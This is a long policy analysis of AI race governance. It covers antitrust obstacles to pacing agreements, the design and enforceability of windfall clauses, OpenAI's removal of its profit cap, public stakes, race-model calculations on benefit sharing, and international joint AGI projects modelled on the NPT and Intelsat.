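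Existing antitrust exemptions help only in part. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures. If the members notify the government, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, instead of the usual three times that amount. A shared safety laboratory could qualify as a research venture, but a promise by companies to hold back their own products is unlikely to.

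The Defense Production Act may offer AI companies another legal way to agree to slow down. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defense. Companies that follow such an agreement have a defense against antitrust claims. Officials used the law in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. That agreement was meant to get more supplies to hospitals, and nobody has tested whether the law could cover an agreement to produce less.

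Customers can bring antitrust cases too, and Holland & Knight lists private lawsuits among the risks of a pacing arrangement. Plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and the leaders' public support for slowing down would be weak evidence of one on its own, because rivals who act alike or say similar things may each have their own reasons. The law also allows companies to lobby together for legislation that limits competition. Altman's talk of coordinating a pause with rivals comes closer to what the Sherman Act forbids, but suggesting a pause does not amount to an agreement. Even a weak case can discourage companies from talking to one another, because defending it is expensive and losing could mean triple damages.

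### An exemption, guidance or a law

One remedy is a narrow version of the antitrust waiver that Amodei mentions. The main argument for it is that a company slowing down alone loses ground to its rivals, as OpenAI says it did in September. Regulators could issue guidance on when they would sue companies, but customers could still sue, and judges would not have to follow the guidance. Congress could provide real protection by passing an exemption limited to waiting periods and safety thresholds. The law could also require officials to attend the meetings, forbid any discussion of prices or customers, and set an expiry date.

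The case for guidance alone is that much safety work needs no exemption. Companies can already publish safety research, develop common tests and admit evaluators without much legal risk, and each can slow down by itself. An exemption would let a few powerful companies lawfully agree to offer customers less. Regulators would find it hard to tell a delay for safety from one that merely saved the companies money.

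Guidance is probably enough for companies to share tests and research, but it would not be enough for them to jointly limit the pace of development, the part of Amodei's second step that would do most to slow the race.

A law that imposed the same waiting period on all companies would largely avoid the problem, because they would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with each other. It would also bind companies that did not want to slow down, which matters because, in the race model, a safety rule that leaves out a serious competitor can make a disaster more likely.

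Members of Congress have proposed several kinds of law. In July 2026, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* describes it as a national version of existing state laws on safety plans and incident reports, with a new power to order emergency shutdowns. It would also permanently stop states from making their own rules in this area, whereas Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas. Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

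### Does pacing protect the leaders?

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown because they are ahead. Alberto regards Anthropic and OpenAI as dominant at the frontier and doubts that others will catch up. If every company slowed equally, those two would keep their lead and could spend less on defending it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that only large companies can afford the lawyers such rules require, so they will end up writing the rules and shutting others out. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never discusses how to control the officials who could switch it off. Amodei does ask for a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions, but he does not specify most of it.

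The timing added to the suspicion, because Amodei's second essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. The shares rose by about 7% that morning. Tech Trenches is scornful of the essay but admits that index funds had to buy Anthropic's shares that day, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise.

Only some of Amodei's proposals would favor the leaders. Compulsory tests and audits would, because they cost a small company a larger share of its income than they cost Anthropic. But the waiting period would probably hurt the leader most, since it applies to models significantly more capable than those already in use. A follower whose new model only matched existing ones might not have to wait, and could catch up. Amodei also says that companies that obey the new rules should still face lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness, whereas a company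 looking mainly for protection would have asked for immunity.

Rules that benefit Anthropic could also be good for everyone else, so its motives are not enough to judge whether the rules are wise. Suspicion of self-interest is most justified for a private agreement, because the leading companies would write the terms themselves and decide who else could join.

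## What is a windfall clause, and could it be enforced?

A company that slows down starts falling behind its competitors at once. Signing a windfall clause is a much smaller sacrifice, because the company only promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous, and it can develop AI as it likes in the meantime.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Under his "common good principle", people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. A company could follow this principle by promising to share with everyone any profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. Since almost no company expects to earn that much, the promise would cost very little to make.

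In a talk titled *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe (2019) described a formula for calculating how much a company must give away based on its earnings. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) set out the full design in a report with the same title, though they write that they are not very confident anyone should adopt the clause. OpenAI was among the report's funders.

### The contract and the schedule

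An AI company would sign the contract with a distributor, an organization set up to receive and spend the money. The contract would bind the company from the day it signed, but the company would pay nothing until its yearly profits passed a threshold. Courts often refuse to enforce a promise to make a gift. American courts are more willing when the gift is to a charity, although some states require the charity to have already acted on the promise, for example by hiring staff. The distributor could also promise something in return, such as publicity, which would make the agreement an ordinary contract.

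Companies might sign a windfall clause because the benefits come early, while any large payments would come years later, if at all. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a signatory to find it easier to recruit researchers who care about ethics, and to face less pressure for heavy taxes or nationalization.

The payments depend on profits before tax, measured against gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues offer this schedule as an illustration:

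| Part of the company's profits, as a share of gross world product | Share given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The schedule works like income tax brackets. A company with profits equal to 2% of gross world product would owe nothing on the first 0.1%, one hundredth of the next 0.9% (0.009% of gross world product), and a fifth of the last 1% (0.2%). The total is 0.209% of gross world product, about a tenth of the company's profits. In another of the report's examples, a company that made $5 trillion in 2060 would give away $488 billion.

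O'Keefe and colleagues chose the schedule to meet six criteria, including transparency, scale-sensitivity and adequacy. Transparency means that outsiders can easily work out what a company owes. Scale-sensitivity means that the amount depends on the size of the world economy, because a profit that is extraordinary today may be ordinary after decades of fast growth. Adequacy means that the amount is large enough to help with problems that AI might cause, such as mass unemployment.

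Companies should make small payments well before they earn a windfall (pre-windfall commitment). This gives the distributor practice while little money is at stake, and a company that has been paying for years cannot easily claim that it never meant to be bound. A company should always keep more money if it earns more, so that it has no reason to hold its profits down (incentive alignment). Signing should not put a company at a serious disadvantage against rivals that have not signed (competitiveness).

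Adequacy and competitiveness conflict, and the illustrative schedule favors competitiveness. A company with annual profits equal to 1% of gross world product, more than a trillion dollars, would give away less than 1% of those profits.

### Who would owe money now?

In 2020 the state oil company Saudi Aramco was the only company with profits above the first threshold. Apple, the most profitable technology company, had profits of about 0.06% of gross world product in 2018.

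Several technology companies have since passed the threshold. The world economy produced roughly $117 trillion in 2025, by the International Monetary Fund's estimate, which puts the first threshold at about $117 billion. The companies' annual accounts give these approximate results:

| Company and financial year | Profit before tax | Share of gross world product | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google's parent), 2025 | $159 billion | 0.14% | $420 million |
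| Nvidia, year to January 2026 | $141 billion | 0.12% | $240 million |
| Apple, year to September 2025 | $133 billion | 0.11% | $160 million |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | $124 billion | 0.11% | $70 million |

The four would together owe less than $1 billion on profits of more than $550 billion. The schedule counts all of a company's profits, so Apple would owe money because of its phone profits. None of the four is close to the second threshold, where the large payments begin. Alphabet's profits would have to grow more than sevenfold to reach it.

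OpenAI would owe nothing. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public* reported in May 2026 that the company expected to burn $25 billion that year and not to have positive cash flow until 2029. OpenAI projected revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030. Even if a fifth of that were profit, the $56 billion would be less than half of the 2025 threshold. A company could therefore lead the field for years without paying anything, while its chip supplier paid a little.

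### Where the money would go

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three kinds of distributor. One is a fund managed by experts in fields such as public health and economics, who would pay for whatever projects did the most good worldwide. To prevent favoritism, the managers would come from different countries, and none could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own. The fund's charter could also let an outside party sue managers who misused the money.

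The second is a Windfall Trust, which would make every living person an equal beneficiary. The third, an AI for Good Fund, would pay teams to use AI on widely shared goals such as ending hunger. Governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives could share control of the fund.

Paying everyone equally is the easiest option to defend politically, but each person would get little. If the company in the 2060 example shared its $488 billion among ten billion people, each would get about $49 that year. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found that some health programs, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar than cash payments. A panel of experts could choose such programs, but it would be spending more than most governments do, and nobody would have voted for it. Giving the public some control over the panel would help, but it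 could steer money away from the most effective projects.

### May a company promise this much?

A windfall clause might conflict with directors' duty to act in their company's interests, because it could commit the company to giving away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues look mainly at the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Delaware courts rarely second-guess business decisions that directors make in good faith, but they require gifts to be reasonable. They take guidance from federal tax law, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. Payments under the schedule would exceed 10% of profits once profits passed about 1.9% of gross world product.

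O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of making a $5 trillion profit in 2060 and would then owe $488 billion every year. Discounting future payments by 10% a year, they put the cost in 2019 at about $650 million. That is somewhat more than the largest American corporate donor gave in 2015.

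One argument for enforcing a windfall clause is that it resembles stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Investors had valued the entire company at $100 million earlier that year, so the options were reasonable pay at the time. Shareholders who object to a windfall clause would also usually have only about three years from signing to bring this kind of claim in Delaware courts.

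This defense is strongest for companies that are unlikely to pay. If the chance of a windfall were 10% instead of 1%, the expected cost would be $6.5 billion, and directors would need to show much larger benefits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that companies will become less willing to sign as a windfall gets closer. The best time to ask the companies that matter most to sign may already have passed, since their investors are now paying for the chance of very large profits.

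### Ways to avoid paying

A signatory might try to book its profits in a subsidiary that had not signed. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues would have the parent company sign and base the amount owed on the whole group's worldwide profits. The obligation would be harder to evade than ordinary corporate tax, because moving profits to a tax haven would not change the amount owed. The company also could not hand all its profits to shareholders first, since a company must take account of its debts before it pays dividends.

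A company could still keep its profits low by spending heavily. The payments could instead depend on its market value, which managers cannot hold down without upsetting shareholders, but then the company might owe money it did not have. In April 2026, for example, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion when it was spending far more than it earned.

The most serious way for a signatory to escape the clause is to sell its AI to a company that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this would not pay. The sale price would count as profit, so the distributor would get its share of that instead, and shareholders would lose money if the AI sold for less than its full value.

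John Bridge, a law student at the time, describes a way around this in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*. Suppose a large shareholder privately believes that one of the company's divisions has an 80% chance of producing a windfall. The shareholder gets the company to sell that division to a company that has not signed the clause, in exchange for shares, and to pass those shares on to its own shareholders. They still own any future windfall, but the company that signed the clause never earns it. If few people know what the division is worth, the price can be low, and O'Keefe and colleagues' argument no longer works.

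The distributor could sue for breach of contract, but Bridge doubts that an English court would award it much. The usual remedy is damages for what the distributor has lost. If no windfall has arrived yet, the judge has to estimate the chance that one would have, and English courts award nothing for losses that are only "remote speculation". Before a windfall arrives, a judge might regard the claim that one company will soon earn more than 1% of the world's output as speculation.

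A court could instead order the company to keep its promise, a remedy called specific performance. But courts usually refuse when money would be adequate compensation. They also will not undo a sale to a buyer who acted honestly, so the distributor would have to prove that the buyer knew the company was breaking its promise.

If the remedies are this weak, breaking the promise may be cheaper than keeping it, which economists call efficient breach. For example, if a company expected to owe $100 billion but saw only a 30% chance of losing in court and paying in full, breaking the promise would cost it $30 billion on average, plus legal fees. Damage to its reputation might still deter it, though less so if its owners were about to become extremely rich.

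Bridge suggests several ways to make the clause easier to enforce. The contract could leave the estimate of damages to a panel of AI experts, although the company would want skeptics on it. Both sides could state in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation, but a court might strike this out as an excessive penalty. Promising a special class of shares instead of cash would help more, because courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something the other side cannot buy elsewhere. Bridge does not think any of these changes would stop a determined company with good lawyers from getting out of the clause.

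Bridge's analysis covers only English law, and he recommends getting an experienced barrister's opinion on it. The problem is also narrower than his title suggests, because he accepts that a court would be much less skeptical once the company had earned a windfall and refused to pay. The main danger is that the AI leaves the company before then. In *England & Wales & Windfalls*, he adds that English courts tend to read duties of good faith narrowly, while American contract law implies such a duty in every contract. He advises companies outside England not to choose English law for the agreement.

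He also sees a small risk from competition law. If several AI companies publicly urged one another to sign, the British regulator might treat this as coordination between rivals and declare the agreements void. A company that had just earned a windfall might be happy to accept the fine if that released it from its commitment.

Even a perfect contract depends on courts that can enforce it. A company that earned a windfall would be among the most powerful organizations in the world, and it might have better AI than anyone suing it. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that such a company could out-argue its opponents or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest requiring the company to pay the distributor's legal fees and share any AI that would give it an advantage in court. The distributor could also own part of the company. These measures depend on the company still obeying court orders,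 which O'Keefe and colleagues concede no contract can guarantee.

### OpenAI's profit cap

O'Keefe and colleagues pointed to OpenAI as a precedent. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 but needed billions of dollars for computers and staff. When it created a for-profit arm to raise the money, it limited what investors and employees could earn (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, which controlled the company. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors.

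Sam Altman explained the reasoning in 2020. He said that if OpenAI succeeded, it might capture almost unlimited value, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the remark.

*Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”* collects press reports from 2023 that the cap was to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would take a cap of 100 times to about 620 times after ten years. Fortune (2025) reported in May that OpenAI planned to remove the cap altogether. Altman said that demand for AI had been greater than expected and that a normal structure would make it easier to raise capital. OpenAI also argued that a cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors.

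The change took effect in October 2025, after almost a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now hold ordinary shares with no limit on their value. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The foundation still appoints the company's directors.

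As a simplified example of what the public gained and lost, suppose investors had put in $10 billion with returns capped at 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit received only what was left after they reached the cap.

| Total eventually paid out | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

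The foundation now does better than it would have under the cap if OpenAI is very successful, but worse if OpenAI's success is extreme, which is the case the cap was meant for. The warrant would make up part of that difference. The actual caps varied between investors, so the level of success at which the foundation starts to do worse is unknown.

By the end of 2025 the foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion, more than the assets of any other American charity, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. Comparing its giving with its holdings is a little unfair, because the foundation had held the shares for only two months and started the year with $14 million. But its wealth depends almost entirely on OpenAI's share price, and most of its directors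 also sit on the company's board.

OpenAI could drop the cap without breaking its promise because the people who controlled the structure agreed to change it. The main outsiders with power to object were two state officials. Elon Musk's $150 billion lawsuit against the change failed. A windfall clause would be stronger in one respect, because an independent distributor would have to agree to any change. But the distributor would need its own money and a reason to refuse a smaller immediate payment.

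### A clause or a tax?

Governments could tax windfall profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that a tax would have more democratic legitimacy and that companies would probably be more likely to pay it. A tax would also apply to companies that refused to sign a clause. With a voluntary clause, investors may prefer companies that have made no promise, which would give the less generous companies an advantage. A signatory could reduce this problem by paying in shares and giving new investors a prior claim on profits. O'Keefe and colleagues write that the clause may not be worth pursuing if the problem proves unavoidable.

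Supporters of the clause mainly argue that its money could go to any country. A national tax would mostly benefit the country that collected it, and the most profitable AI companies are in rich countries. A worldwide tax could share the money more widely, but the United States has already won an exemption from part of the global minimum tax, and rich countries rejected the first plan for sharing profits from the seabed. A company can sign a clause without waiting for governments to agree, and before it is rich enough to lobby against a tax.

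A windfall clause could not stop governments from taxing the company as well. At the 20% rate, the clause would take about as much as ordinary corporate tax does. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause, with an independent body judging whether a particular tax was good enough.

The clause makes most sense as a fallback in case governments fail to act. A tax would be much more reliable against a company that wanted to avoid paying, because a state can change the rules when someone finds a loophole, while a distributor is bound by the contract it signed. But only a tax that several governments agreed to share would do much for people in countries without AI companies.

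### Public stakes and funds

Several current proposals would give the public a share of AI companies without waiting for a windfall. In July 2026 OpenAI was discussing giving the US government a 5% stake before going public, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026). Revell's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (2026) reports that Altman postponed the offering in September, saying that safety should come first.

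At the April valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake would be worth about $43 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. Unlike a windfall clause, the stake would have value immediately, and its value would grow with the company. But people in other countries would get nothing. The government would also own part of a company it is supposed to regulate, and would lose money if strict rules lowered the share price.

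Altman proposed a broader version in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would give shares worth 2.5% of their market value to a national fund, which would make payments to every adult citizen. OpenAI would owe about $21 billion in the first year, nearly as much as its yearly revenue of $25 billion. Because it would pay in shares, it would not need the cash, and existing shareholders would bear the cost by each owning a smaller part of the company. In October 2025 Anthropic published a list of policy ideas that included taxes on AI use and national funds that own stakes in AI.

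Norway has run a fund like this on its oil revenue for decades, and by 2020 it was worth more than $1 trillion. But Norway's government controlled the oil from the start, whereas an AI fund would have to acquire shares that already belong to someone. O'Keefe and colleagues considered a worldwide fund that would buy large stakes in AI companies and give everyone a vote. They concluded that it would be extremely expensive and that directors would resist it. Alphabet's structure would make it impossible there. If the US government took the shares instead, the Constitution might require it to pay for them.

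A nonprofit called the Windfall Trust now studies ways to share the gains from AI, but nobody has yet set up a trust that could make payments to the whole world. Such a trust would need a regular income, but the public funds now under discussion would mostly keep the money in their own countries.

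## Would sharing the gains weaken the incentive to race?

A windfall clause could make AI development safer as well as spread its profits. If the winner of a race must give much of its prize to causes its rivals also care about, losing hurts those rivals less, so everyone has less reason to neglect safety. Bova and colleagues calculate the size of this effect in the race model, where the competitor with the highest score (capability minus safety level) builds the powerful AI.

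### A windfall clause in the race model

Under the clause, the winner gives away a share *t* of its prize. The effect on racing depends on what competitors think of the recipients. Donation enmity, *w*, measures how much a competitor dislikes the recipients getting the money, from 0 (as good as winning the money itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). At a donation enmity of 0.2, a company values each dollar it gives away at 80 cents.

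If there is no disaster, the prize is worth 1 − *tw* to the winner and (1 − *t*)(1 − *e*) + *t*(1 − *w*) to a loser, where *e* is the enmity between competitors. The donated part is worth the same to both, so the winner is better off only because of the part it keeps. The clause therefore has the same effect on behavior as multiplying enmity by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *tw*).

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than its rival's and enmity is 0.8. Without a clause requiring the winner to give away part of the prize, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If the winner has to give away half the prize and donation enmity is 0.2, the effective enmity falls to 0.44 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.45. The winner's payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.405, because its much higher chance of enjoying the prize outweighs the prize's smaller size. The loser's payoff also rises, from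 0.05 to 0.225.

The same formulas give the results for other pledges:

| Share of the prize given away | Chance of avoiding disaster | Winner's payoff | Loser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| 10% | 27% | 0.267 | 0.071 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.405 | 0.225 |
| 79% | 100% | 0.842 | 0.674 |

With a 79% pledge, the leader can take full precautions without fear that its rival will overtake it. With a larger pledge, the winner would give up more without making anyone safer.

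### When companies would join

Companies could sign before anyone knows who will lead. If they pledge the whole prize, nobody gains by cutting corners, and each company can expect a payoff of 1 − *w*, where *w* is the donation enmity. They should sign if that is more than they expect from racing. The clause is most attractive when the race is most dangerous. With two competitors, an enmity of 1 and a capability ceiling of 0.5, racing gives each an expected payoff of only 0.08, so both would gain from signing even at a donation enmity of 0.9. In a milder race, with an enmity of 0.5 and a ceiling of 2, they would gain only at a donation enmity of about 0.4 or less.

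If the companies already know who is ahead, a clause that benefits the leader also benefits the others, so it is enough to check whether the leader gains. Some clause will benefit the leader if donation enmity is no higher than 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the leader's safety level without a clause. In the example above, that limit is 0.8. But a clause that gives away too little can leave the leader worse off than no clause. At a donation enmity of 0.7, giving away half the prize would lower the leader's payoff from 0.25 to 0.21, while giving away 90% would raise it to 0.34. If the leader is so far ahead that it would take full precautions without a clause, signing one only lowers its payoff.

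A company that refused to sign would still benefit if a rival that had signed won the race, and it would keep all the gains if it won. To stop companies from waiting for others to go first, Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has signed. A company that signs then gives up nothing unless all its rivals are bound too. But any one competitor can block the clause, including a foreign company whose government forbids it to sign.

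Bova and colleagues also conclude that companies would rarely want to abandon the clause after learning who was ahead, although the leader might want a weaker one. However, OpenAI removed its profit cap when it needed more capital, and the model does not include that need.

### Would a realistic clause be large enough?

O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative schedule takes about a tenth of the profits of a company that earns 2% of gross world product. In the example, a pledge of that size raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 25% to only 27%. Even a company earning 10% of gross world product would give away only 18% of its profits, which would raise the chance to 29%. To change how companies race, a clause would have to take most of the winner's profits.

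In the model, the clause also improves safety only if companies care about the recipients. A company interested only in its own profits has a donation enmity of 1, and the clause then does nothing for safety, however much the company must donate. The leader in the example would gain from a suitable clause only if it valued a donated dollar at 20 cents or more. Some founders and employees of AI companies may well value donations that highly, but ordinary shareholders probably would not. Paying the money to the losing companies would avoid this problem, but American competition law generally forbids rivals to pool their profits.

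Competitors may also want things they cannot give to a charity. Bova and colleagues assume that the winner can give away any part of its prize. They suggest that the prize could be economic power as well as money, but a government that gained a military advantage could hardly donate half of it. If half the prize were power that the winner kept, giving away all its profit would be a pledge of only 50%, which leaves a 55% chance of disaster in the example.

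Finally, the model assumes that nobody can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. The clause appeals most to companies that are already worried about a disaster, because a company convinced that its own AI is safe would see the cost of the clause but little benefit.

### Access in exchange for restraint

Governments could share more than companies' profits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three options. A leading country could share the resources for building AI, such as chips, data and training; give others access to finished systems; or share the proceeds, for example through a global fund. It could make any of these conditional on the recipient joining an agreement to reduce the risks.

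The offer would appeal most to countries that are unlikely to win the race. Suppose a country thinks it has a 5% chance of building the most powerful AI first, values winning at 100 and expects nothing if it loses. Ignoring the cost of racing, its chance of winning is worth 5, so it would do better with reliable access to another country's AI, even if that access were worth only 20. A country with a 40% chance would want at least 40. Sharing could therefore persuade many countries not to start their own projects, but not the one or two rivals the leader fears most. Persuading the other countries could still be useful, because some of them make chips or chipmaking machines, and any of them could host companies trying to escape a limit.

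The closest precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they gained help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses and inspects facilities for signs of weapons work. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but *Governing dual-use technologies* notes that it has no authority to act against the violating country.

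In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Only nine have them today, although dozens more could probably build them. Access to civilian technology is one of several reasons they haven't. American promises to defend countries such as Japan and West Germany also reduced those countries' need for their own bombs. Civilian help sometimes made it easier to build a bomb. India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

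Separating peaceful from dangerous uses would be harder with AI than with nuclear power. The fuel for an ordinary power reactor cannot explode like a bomb, and turning it into weapons material takes further steps that inspectors can look for. A general-purpose model that helps a country write software may also help it break into a rival's networks. A leader could reduce this risk by keeping the model's weights and offering access over the internet, where it can monitor use and cut off anyone who misuses the model.

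But the power to cut off access also makes the offer less attractive. A country that gave up its own AI industry could have to meet whatever demands the provider made, whether for money or for votes at the United Nations. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could end up more vulnerable than before if it planned around promised benefits and the leader then withdrew them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international body that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to countries that the market serves poorly. It would be harder for one government to use such a body to pressure other countries, but the body would need its own supply of models and chips.

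### Why technology may work better than money

Paying a rival to stay out of the race would be hard to sustain, although it seems simpler than sharing technology with it. The rival would fall further behind each year until it could no longer threaten to catch up, and the leader would then have no reason to keep paying. A rival that expected this would refuse the deal, or demand all the money upfront and then keep racing.

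*The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a different bargain, in which the rival gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Those discoveries keep the rival strong enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise, so the leader has a lasting reason to comply. In the model, such a bargain can hold even if neither side can fully monitor the other.

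When the reward for coming first is high, the bargain works only if the gap between the leader and its rival is moderate. A leader that is far ahead has little to fear from its rival and little reason to share. If the rival is close behind, it may prefer to try to win. When both sides are improving quickly, the gap may not stay moderate for long.

Sharing can also start a race. Dennis and colleagues point out that sharing narrows the gap, which may give the lagging country a real chance of winning. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile laggard avoids a risky technology until it catches up, so helping it catch up could remove its reason to wait. The safest things to share are those that also protect the giver. The United States already gives other governments, including China's, data on the positions of satellites, because a collision would threaten every country's satellites. AI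 that finds and repairs weaknesses in software might be similar, though anyone who can find a weakness can also exploit it.

Payments would suit poorer countries with no realistic prospect of leading in AI. The ozone treaty's fund worked by covering the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, which officials could estimate, but nobody can estimate what a major power would lose by letting a rival build superintelligence first.

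### Owning part of the winner

Rivals could also buy shares in each other's companies. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes an American company that would try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people can. People and governments around the world could invest in it. Even governments that the United States considers rivals could each buy perhaps up to 20% of the company. The US government would promise not to seize the company or force foreigners to sell their shares.

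Open ownership lowers enmity in the race model, because a country that owns part of the winner gets part of the prize. It also needs no new international organization, since investors can already buy shares in companies such as Alphabet. Bostrom argues that open ownership is fairer than an American state project, which would leave out about 96% of the world's people. But most people own few shares or none, so the richest investors would receive most of the gains.

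Bostrom accepts that shares would not persuade America's rivals to abandon their own AI projects today, though the shares might make those projects smaller or less urgent. If the US government kept the most capable models for itself, foreign shareholders would receive dividends but could still be defenseless. Chinese investors would also have to trust American courts to protect their property during a crisis between the two countries. They have reason to doubt this, since Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

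### Building it together

Pooled development goes further, because it replaces rival projects with a joint one. If nobody can overtake that project, its members have nothing to gain by skimping on safety. But unless they also stop others from building frontier AI, the joint project will still have competitors.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a joint project with a legal monopoly. Members of the consortium would ban all other training runs above a set size, with a suggested threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Cloud computing companies would enforce the ban within each country, and members would check on one another. Members would not sell advanced AI chips to countries that stayed out.

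The consortium would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them provably safe. It would build slightly stronger ones only after that, and if it could not show that a model was safe, it would stop and wait for new ideas. Its first products would be narrow systems for scientific problems such as curing cancer. Giving these results to another member would cost almost nothing, so the consortium could share them equally. *Taking control* (2023) recommends the same institution alongside a global compute cap, so researchers could take their time.

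Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss whether governments would accept the ban, but they acknowledge other difficulties. A single laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many groups trying different ideas, so they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. A method that made small models safer could also make large ones more capable if it leaked. Inviting researchers from every member country would make secrets harder to keep, so all members might have to obey the ban while only some took part in the most advanced research.

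People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, but the name covers several different ideas. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists a shared supply of compute for researchers, a laboratory for public goods such as clean energy, and a laboratory to study how to control AI. None of these would end the race, because companies could carry on as before. A frontier project would also cost far more than CERN, which spends less than $2 billion a year, a small fraction of OpenAI's budget for computing power.

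### The satellite precedent

Intelsat, the organization that built the first global satellite communications network, may be a better model for ownership. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the arrival of advanced AI, explains that the United States could have built the network alone but chose a joint project. The United States did so partly to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War, and partly because it expected the telephone company AT&T to build a private monopoly that served only rich countries.

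In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed an interim agreement. Members invested money and in return received satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to the inventions. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1% at first and guaranteed it at least 50.5% later. The most important decisions also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members, so some European countries had to agree. After 60 days of deadlock, 8.5% was enough for certain decisions, such as those on budgets and launches. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could not block those decisions forever.

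Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969. In 1973 a permanent agreement capped the American vote at 40%. The United States had accepted from the start that it would lose influence later in exchange for quick decisions and control over the early ones.

Intelsat succeeded under easier conditions than an AI project would face. The Soviet Union never joined, but its competing network did not begin until 1971 and stayed small. China is a much closer competitor in AI. Armed forces also built their own satellite systems, so Intelsat members did not have to share the most sensitive technology. In AI, one frontier model could serve both civilian and military purposes. But the United States needs its allies more this time, because it depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. That gives allies more leverage to demand a share of control.

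Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model to AI. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and could settle most questions by itself. The most important decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of all votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The founders might be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half the data centers would be outside the United States, and every founder would have a switch that could shut the centers down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, so that none could take the finished model for itself.

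Countries that stayed out of the project but agreed not to train frontier models would still get cheap access to its models, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of a 10% shareholding. Countries that neither joined nor agreed would lose all AI-related trade. China could join later, though not as a founder. The plan combines several ways of reducing enmity, but the project would also train models perhaps three to ten times larger than companies otherwise would, to build a lead that would let it slow down later. If China did not join, it might see the project only as an American-led attempt to win the race and speed up in response.

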